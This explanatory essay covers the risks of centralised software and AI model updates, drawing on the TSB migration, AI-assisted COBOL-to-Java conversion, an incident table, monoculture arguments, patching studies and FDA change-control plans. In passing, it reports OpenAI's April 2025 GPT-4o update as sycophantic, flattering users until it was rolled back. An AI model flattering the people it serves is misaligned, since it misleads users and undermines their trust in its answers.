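The US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly warned about old federal systems. In 2019 it listed ten critical systems that were between 8 and 51 years old. In July 2025 it named 11 as most in need of modernisation. Of those 11, eight used outdated programming languages and seven had known security weaknesses. The security weaknesses are more urgent, because a system written in an old language can still be safe if its staff understand the language.

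### The unemployment claims of 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, millions of Americans applied for unemployment benefits within weeks, and many state systems could not handle the volume. Phil Murphy, the governor of New Jersey, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, which made the language look like the cause of the failures.

COBOL was at most part of the cause. The historian Mar Hicks wrote later that year that New Jersey's COBOL programs had kept working and that the fault was in the Java website people used to apply. Florida's website also broke down, although the state had replaced its benefits system in 2013. A new system can also fail under a sudden load if nobody has prepared it for one.

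There is better evidence that old systems were slow to change. Congress created new unemployment benefits in spring 2020, and states had to program the new rules before they could pay them. The economist Michael Navarrete found that card spending fell further in states whose benefit systems used COBOL, which is consistent with people there waiting longer for their money. But states that keep old software may also have fewer staff or worse websites, so we can't conclude from this comparison that COBOL itself caused the delay.

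### TSB's failed migration

The British bank TSB had once been part of Lloyds Banking Group and was still paying Lloyds to use its computer system. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new platform owned by its Spanish parent, Sabadell. The customers' records arrived correctly, but the platform began to fail as soon as people used it. Many customers could not get into their accounts online, and branches and phone banking also had problems.

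TSB had 5.2 million customers at the time. UK regulators found that the first failures affected all its branches and a significant proportion of those customers, and that the bank took until December to return to normal. TSB put the cost in 2018 at about £330 million. It paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 the regulators fined it £48.65 million for failures in planning and managing the move.

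TSB's old platform had been working, so customers would have been better off that week if the bank had kept it. This is managers' strongest argument for postponing a replacement, but it is weaker over ten years because the old system keeps getting more expensive to run and fewer people know how to change it.

TSB moved most of its customers at once. Moving a small group first would have exposed fewer people to the faults, as a staged release of the CrowdStrike file would have. But a bank that moves customers in groups has to run two systems for months and make payments work between them. Reversing a change is also harder for a bank than for the provider of a chat model, because the bank has to copy every payment customers have made on the new platform back to the old one.

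### Tests of conversion by AI

AI models can now translate COBOL into Java in minutes, which could keep the shortage of programmers from being an obstacle to retiring COBOL systems. Published tests suggest that the models do well on short exercises but much worse on programs with many business rules.

Dau and colleagues trained a model specifically for COBOL that translated up to 84% of short exercises into working Java on the first attempt. It managed 35% from Java to COBOL, while general models scored close to zero. The shortage of public COBOL to learn from helps explain the gap. The exercises are textbook problems without databases or undocumented exemptions. Two of the five researchers work for FPT Software, a software company.

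Ahmed and Galib used eight invented programs of about 200 to 300 lines, each with at least three rules that were only implicit in the code. When they asked GPT-4o mini to convert each program in a single step, the results passed 12% of the tests on average. Splitting the work among four AI agents, which first listed the rules and then wrote new code, raised this to about 24%. An extra round of corrections did not improve the average, and in one program it fixed two rules but broke seven others.

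These scores probably understate what current AI can do. The models were mostly old, one person wrote all eight programs, and some results scored zero because the new code would not run. A newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed every test on one program in a single step, but averaged only 16%. With so few programs, choosing different ones could easily change the averages.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), a case study, reports a better result. A coding agent converted 12 features of an older system in 59 minutes for about $50. Of the 331 database operations and business rules that the researchers checked, 70% matched the original. An organisation can afford to try this at that price, but it still has to find the 30% that don't match, which costs more than the conversion.

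The most demanding test comes from the payments company American Express. In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) converted a COBOL program of 33,429 lines, more than 100 times as long as most of Ahmed and Galib's. They had no test data for it, so AI agents proposed inputs that would send the program down paths it had not yet taken. Prepared answers replaced the databases and other programs it normally communicates with. Ordinary software, not an AI model, then ran the COBOL and Java versions on the same inputs and compared their output, requests to other systems and final values.

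The team ended up with 849 test cases. Along the way, it found 61 defects and corrected the software that generated the Java. The two versions then matched in all 849 cases, which covered 78% of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take at each decision). More tests of the same kind would have helped less and less, because the first 50 covered 48% of the branches and the last 449 added only about 10 percentage points.

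To check how far a perfect match could be trusted, the researchers then planted 450 faults in the Java code, one at a time, and reran the tests. The tests caught 47.6% of them. They caught every deleted instruction to save data, as long as a test reached that part of the code, but could not detect faults in rounding and precision.

Missing a rounding rule is a serious mistake in financial software. Suppose an account earns £2.679 in interest one month. COBOL normally cuts off the extra digit and pays £2.67, unless the programmer has told it to round. If the Java version rounds to £2.68, the customer gets an extra penny. A bank with three million such accounts would pay out £30,000 too much every month, and no customer would have a reason to complain.

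The planted faults are not a random sample of the mistakes an AI model makes, so the 47.6% can't be used to calculate how many real defects remain. Ferenczi and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the new program will behave the same in real use. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) finds that none of the alternatives is sufficient alone. A mathematical proof would be ideal but is rarely practical, experts are too slow and scarce to review everything, and AI models that judge translations often lack sufficient knowledge of the IBM software that COBOL programs run with.

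Organisations therefore often run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one. This can reveal differences that tests missed, because real customers supply the inputs. But the organisation has to pay for both systems, and a difference in how they apply a yearly rule may take a year to appear.

AI may be more useful at first for explaining old programs than for replacing them. The agents in Ahmed and Galib's test found 92% of the rules in the eight programs, but the code they then wrote broke most of them. The 92% figure may be too high, because another AI model helped draw up the list of rules the agents were supposed to find. Still, a mistake in a written description does less immediate harm than one in a running payment system, and an employee who knows the business can correct it before anyone changes the code.

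## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the ten cases. Where a case included several events, its row covers the one with the clearest record.

| Case | Who controlled the change | Share reached | Time to notice | Time to repair | Remote repair? | Could users refuse or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | All ChatGPT users of the model | 3 days | About 1 day | Yes | No |
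| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Anthropic | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Up to 30 days | 12 to 14 days | Yes | No |
| Grok's restored instructions, July 2025 | xAI | Everyone using the bot on X | Up to 13 hours | At least 3 hours, by switching it off | Yes | No |
| `deepseek-chat` alias | DeepSeek | Every customer using the alias | Depended on customers' own tests | Only DeepSeek could restore an old version | Yes | For about two weeks after one upgrade |
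| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government and Anthropic | All customers | About 2 days | 19 days offline | Yes | No |
| First removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Most ChatGPT users | At once | 1 to 3 days, for paying users | Yes | Only Enterprise customers |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Each holder of a copy | No existing copy | Over a year | Never, for existing copies | No | Yes |
| Tesla Autopilot recall, 2023 | Tesla | Almost all its US cars | About 2 years of investigation | Unclear whether the remedy worked | Yes | Partly |
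| CrowdStrike file, July 2024 | CrowdStrike | Under 1% of Windows computers | Under 78 minutes | Hours to more than a week | For some computers | No |
| Windows in the NHS, May 2017 | Microsoft wrote the patch, each trust installed it | 34 of 236 trusts infected | Patch came out 8 weeks before the attack | 44% of GP practices had patches after 2 days | No | Yes |

Updates that cause no trouble rarely make news, so these cases can't show how often updates go wrong. They do show which part of the response was slow. OpenAI took three times as long to notice its fault in April 2025 as to undo it, and Anthropic's routing error probably also went unexplained for longer than the repair took. For CrowdStrike, the repair was the slower part, because the fault spread centrally but many computers had to be repaired locally, which is the worst combination in the table.

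The faults in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the NHS's computers lasted a long time. In both cases users could refuse the repair, but neither supplier could install it directly, so some users may have gone without it because they never heard of it.

### Users, hours and the chance of harm

A simple estimate of the damage from a bad update multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = users reached × hours exposed × chance of harm per user per hour

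Suppose an update reaches 100 million people, the provider takes 72 hours to notice the fault and another 24 to undo it, and each user has a one in 10 million chance of harm per hour. The expected number of people harmed is 100,000,000 × 96 × 0.0000001, or 960. The table compares this with three possible outcomes of a trial on 1% of users.

| Release | User-hours of exposure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
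| Everyone at once | 100 million × 96 | 960 |
| 1% first, fault noticed just as quickly | 1 million × 96 | 9.6 |
| 1% for 72 hours, fault missed, then everyone | 1 million × 72 + 100 million × 96 | 967 |
| 1% first, fault noticed after the same number of complaints | 1 million × 7,224 | 722 |

A trial prevents 99% of the harm from a faulty update if it exposes the fault. If the provider measures the wrong thing, the trial prevents none of that harm and adds a little more, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update.

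The last row applies to a provider that waits for complaints to pile up. With a hundredth of the users, the same number of complaints takes 100 times as long to arrive, in this case 300 days. The trial then prevents only the harm that would have occurred during the rollback. A provider can do much better by comparing the complaint rate in the trial group with the rate among everyone else, but a fault as rare as Claude's routing error was at first would still be hard to notice.

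In the formula, every hour carries the same risk. This fits a crash better than it fits flattery, whose effect may build up over many conversations.

### One provider or ten

If every provider has a 10% chance of releasing a bad update in a given period, the average share of users harmed is 0.1 whether one provider serves everyone or ten equal, independent providers each serve a tenth of the users. The averages were also equal for one service and for 100 services in the Grok example.

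The cases differ in how many people are hit at once, which the averages don't show. An outage at one hospital may be manageable because ambulances can go to the next one, but they can't if every hospital in the region is down. Suppose damage grows with the square of the share of users hit, and equals 1 when everyone is hit. The expected damage from the single provider is then 0.1 × 1² = 0.1.

For the ten providers, let X be the number that release a bad update:

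- The average of X is 10 × 0.1 = 1.
- The variance of X is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9.
- The average of X² is the variance plus the square of the average, 0.9 + 1 = 1.9.
- The share of users hit is X/10, so the expected damage is 1.9/100 = 0.019.

To do as well as the ten smaller companies, the single provider would have to cut its chance of a bad update from 10% to 1.9%, about a fifth of the chance at each of them. A large provider can afford better testing, but the ten cases don't show whether better testing would reduce the risk that much.

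With n providers that each have a chance p of a bad update, the expected damage is p² + p(1 − p)/n.

| Independent providers | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.019 |
| Very many | 0.010 |

Having three providers achieves about three quarters of the reduction in damage that having ten does. This assumes that damage grows with the square of the number of people hit. If it grows only in proportion to that number, one provider is no worse than ten. A fault that hits everyone may also end sooner because so many people report it, as they did with Grok.

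Shared suppliers weaken the case for having ten providers. Suppose all ten rely on one supplier, which has a 5% chance of a fault that hits all their users. Each provider also has about a 5.3% risk of its own, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The expected damage is 0.05 from the supplier plus about 0.007 from the providers' separate faults, or 0.057. That is three times the figure for independent providers, even though each provider is as reliable as before. Ten coding tools from different companies share a supplier in this way if they all call the same hosted model.

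### The argument over software monocultures

Computer scientists were worrying about shared faults long before hosted AI models. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, thinks Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for computers, in 1997. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had become a danger to society. They distinguished random faults from cascades, in which an attack spreads from one machine to the next. A spare computer helps when another fails at random, but a spare with the same flaw doesn't protect against a cascade. That requires a different kind of computer. A trade association that had already warned about Microsoft's market power published the report, though it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

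*Freedom to Tinker* (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two reasons why popular software suffers more from viruses. Attackers prefer a common target, and a virus spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable. The blog called the extra risk the "monoculture penalty". With a centralized AI model, the provider itself delivers a bad update to every user, so the harm can spread without an attacker or a virus.

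The columnist Scott Bradner (2004) accepted the argument but considered it irrelevant. An organisation that used ten operating systems with no shared code would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable systems. This objection is weaker than it looks for accidental faults, because three suppliers already bring most of the benefit if they are independent.

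Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later qualified it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and defences, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and expertise, and he argued that one system secured by experts is far safer than two run by people who know them less well. He added that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be less secure because an attacker can choose its weakest part.

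Accidental faults aren't targeted, so having two independent providers nearly halves the expected damage in the calculation above. But Schneier's warning applies when several systems must all work at once, as for a hospital scan.

The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop about the plan, which he wrote up with Ken Birman. They separated three kinds of attack:

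- Configuration attacks exploit the way someone has set up a computer. A monoculture reduces them, because experts can prepare one secure setup for everybody.
- Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself. A monoculture makes them worse, because every machine has the same error.
- Trust attacks exploit assumptions about which machines are safe to communicate with. Diversity can increase this risk, because one compromised machine may give access to the rest.

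The workshop supported the Air Force's plan because it assumed that configuration errors were the main weakness, but it had no data to confirm this. It expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once the easier ones stopped working. Its remedy was artificial diversity, in which software automatically rearranges each copy of a program, for example by storing data in different places in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually fails on another. Birman and Schneider (2009) concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture combined with artificial diversity is a sensible defence.

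Two of the ten cases fit the distinction between poorly managed computers and faults in the software they share. The NHS trusts that WannaCry infected had not installed a patch or managed their firewalls properly, and a central team could have done both for them. In the CrowdStrike case, the fault was in the shared software. Artificial diversity would have helped little, because it typically turns a break-in into a crash, and crashes caused the damage in July 2024.

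### Algorithms that many organisations share

A shared system can do harm even if nobody releases a bad update. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that when firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each firm would have used alone.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants. An algorithm recognises the best applicant 80% of the time and otherwise ranks that person last. If both firms use it, there is a 20% chance that neither hires the best applicant. If each firm instead relies on its own recruiter, who makes the same mistake 25% of the time, and the recruiters' errors are independent, the chance that both firms miss the best applicant is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Each recruiter is less accurate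 than the algorithm, but the second can hire the best applicant if the first one doesn't.

If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same algorithm, and so reject the same people, the figure is 20%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether shared components make outcomes more alike. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, so products that share a model don't always have the same faults.

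*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later reply, calculates the most welfare a hiring market can lose when everyone acts on advice in their own interest. It finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models, but leaves open whether the same holds in other models of monoculture. The result is also compatible with serious harm to a few people, because total welfare can stay high while the same applicant is rejected by every employer. Central repair is especially valuable to that applicant, since one correction can give them another chance with all those employers.

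### Whether automatic updates speed up patching

The best evidence for central control comes from ordinary software. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, using five years of data from 8.4 million computers. It took a median of 45 days for half of the vulnerable computers to get the patch. If half of the remaining computers had been patched every 45 days after that, the average wait would have been about 65 days (45 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The actual average was probably longer, because patching was generally fastest at the beginning.

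Chrome was the only one of the ten programs whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of its groups of vulnerabilities, and all the Chrome versions studied updated automatically. Users' skill also made a difference, since security analysts patched half their computers in 18 days, compared with 24 for software developers.

When exploit code for a vulnerability became available, the median share of computers patched against it was at most 14%. Dumitraș (2015), one of the researchers, cautions that this figure reflects the opportunity for attacks rather than successful attacks, because antivirus software and other defences may still protect an unpatched computer.

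An earlier study, *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009), compared four browsers using server logs from Google, which makes Chrome. Chrome installed updates without asking, while Opera made users go through a full reinstallation. According to the security company Zscaler, 97% of Chrome users had an update after three weeks, compared with 85% of Firefox users, so the share left unprotected was five times as large for Firefox. Neither study assigned people to browsers at random, so part of Chrome's lead could come from the kind of people who chose it. But both found the same advantage, which is easy to explain because automatic updates don't depend on the user's attention.

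Nappa and colleagues also found 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118 days apart, so users with the same flaw had to wait different lengths of time for a fix. Attackers could study the first patch to learn how to attack the program that was still unpatched. Schneier's *Research on Patch Deployment* gives the example of a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player and Reader, which updated separately. Reader's patch took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers.

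These studies measured how quickly patches arrived, not how often a patch caused new trouble.

### Ways to keep central repair and limit common failure

Five designs try to keep fast repair without exposing everyone to the same mistake.

| Design | What it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The number of people who get a fault before the provider notices it | Other users wait for the improvement |
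| Customer delay | Exposure to faults that earlier users discover | Late security repairs |
| Separate urgent channel | The wait for critical repairs | A fast route to everyone, with less testing |
| Independent fallback | Dependence on one system | Two systems to pay for, test and practise with |
| Change plan approved in advance | Untested or unexpected changes | Preparation before launch, and new approval for unplanned changes |

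How much harm a staged release does by delaying an update depends on what the update is for. Delaying a nicer writing style by three days does little harm, but a long trial of an urgent repair can do more harm than it prevents, as in the CrowdStrike example.

This is the argument for a separate urgent channel. But staff may start using it for less urgent changes because it is quicker, as CrowdStrike did with a file meant to gather information. A provider could restrict the channel to switching off a feature or restoring a version that has already run safely. That would still cover many emergencies, but not a new attack that requires new code.

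Letting customers delay updates works best when they can postpone new features but still get urgent repairs. The provider has to separate and label the two, which few AI companies do. Delay also puts responsibility on administrators. Li, Mathur and colleagues (2019) point out that each administrator manages many machines, so one person's late decision can leave a whole organisation open to attack. Pinning a model version has the same drawback.

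A fallback is less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the main system. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If a fifth of each system's failures come from a shared supplier whose outages take down both, they are down together about 0.2% of the time, or 18 hours a year. Opus 4.8 was a useful fallback when Fable 5 went offline, but it would not have helped customers if Anthropic's whole service had failed. They would have needed another company's model, tested in advance on their own work.

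### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for future changes before they make them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the plan for an AI device should describe the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods and tests for each, and their risks and benefits. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The agency issued the current version in August 2025 with the same three components.

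The plan sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. This makes it less tempting to release an update just because most of its results look good. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training data and compare each new version with both the previous one and the original. Suppose a company tolerates a loss of up to two percentage points in accuracy, and each update loses one. Every update would pass when compared with the previous version, but the third would fail when compared with the original.

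Manufacturers must also say whether a change will be the same on every device or adapted to a particular hospital or patient. Local changes could reduce failures shared across devices, but the manufacturer then has many versions to monitor. A plan can't change the device's intended use. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the device.

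For example, the developer of Fibresolve, a lung diagnostic, retrained it under an approved plan, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developer had to check that the new version did not perform worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

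Few manufacturers have such plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Of those plans, 72% contained all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way to notify users. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity but did not know the reason for it. Some manufacturers may prefer not to commit so early, and some may not expect to change their devices much. The figures don't show whether devices with a plan are safer.

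The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A provider of a high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial change, unless it defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

Such a plan would be harder to write for a general chat model. Fibresolve has one task and two main measures of success, while people use ChatGPT for tasks as different as programming and marriage advice. The provider could still set limits, but only for risks it thinks to measure. For example, a rule against lower test scores could have blocked the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt if Anthropic had run its wider tests before release.
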